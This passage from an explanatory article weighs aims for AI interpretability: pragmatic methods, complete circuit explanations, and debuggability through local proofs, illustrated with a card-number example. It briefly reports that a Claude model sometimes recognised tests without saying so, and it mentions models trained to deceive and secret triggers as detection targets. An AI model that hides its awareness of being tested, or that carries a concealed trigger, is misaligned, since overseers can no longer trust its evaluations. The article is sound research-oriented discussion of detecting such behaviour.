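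By contrast, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. They also list ways interpretability could do harm. A partial or wrong explanation can create false confidence, a method can fail once the model is in use, attackers can exploit what researchers learn, and the work takes resources from other safety measures. They treat interpretability as one method among many.

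The findings about Claude models support that cautious position. They revealed things that the models' outputs had not, which is an advantage. But understanding a model makes it safer only if someone acts on what they learn, for example by retraining the model or restricting its use. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 despite a finding it considered concerning.

### What should interpretability aim for?

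Researchers disagree about which kind of understanding to pursue. In late 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and his colleagues argued for pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers work on real models, choose tasks on which they can measure progress, and accept partial understanding if it helps. This approach suits a developer who has to decide about a release this month. For example, auditors did not need a complete account of Opus 4.6 to learn that it sometimes recognised tests without mentioning it. The approach also reveals failures, such as sparse autoencoders doing worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent.

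A measurable task may be a poor stand-in for the real danger. Researchers can train a model to deceive and then check whether their tools catch it, but a model that became deceptive by itself might look different inside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists how well such proxies match the real problem as one of the field's open questions.

Leo Gao, first author of the study of weight-sparse transformers, defends the more ambitious aim of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He expects deeper understanding to remain useful when models change. A tool that works for unknown reasons may stop working on the next model, and its users may not notice. Complete explanations could also support claims that a model lacks something, such as a response to a secret trigger, whereas partial explanations can't because the response may be in the part they leave out.

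The objection to weight-sparse models is that they need far more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability. Ambitious interpretability may still be worth pursuing for the long term, but it can't yet explain the models that companies are releasing.

Somani, who wrote the proof about a quotation-mark circuit, proposes a third aim, debuggability. Researchers would trace a fault to a particular mechanism, change that mechanism, and prove that, on a precisely defined set of inputs, the change works and has no side effects. He explicitly gives up on proving that a model never produces harmful output. He compares this to a web browser, which nobody can prove will never crash, although engineers can prove that particular routines in it handle memory safely.

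Such local proofs could cover more inputs than tests can. Suppose a company wants a model never to repeat a customer's 16-digit card number when it answers a refund request whose wording is fixed except for that number. A proof could cover all 10¹⁶ possible numbers, while testing them at 1,000 per second would take more than 300,000 years.

But customers don't all use the same wording. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens, and the proof would cover only a tiny share of them. Programmers also designed the boundaries between a browser's routines, whereas a circuit in a trained model is surrounded by connections that can change its effect. Somani's proof left those connections out.

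The company can handle card numbers more simply by putting a small verified filter after the model that deletes every 16-digit number from its replies, whatever the customer wrote or the model does. Proofs about a model's internal mechanisms would be more valuable for properties that no filter can check, such as whether the model is giving its honest assessment, but nobody has yet written a formal specification for such properties.
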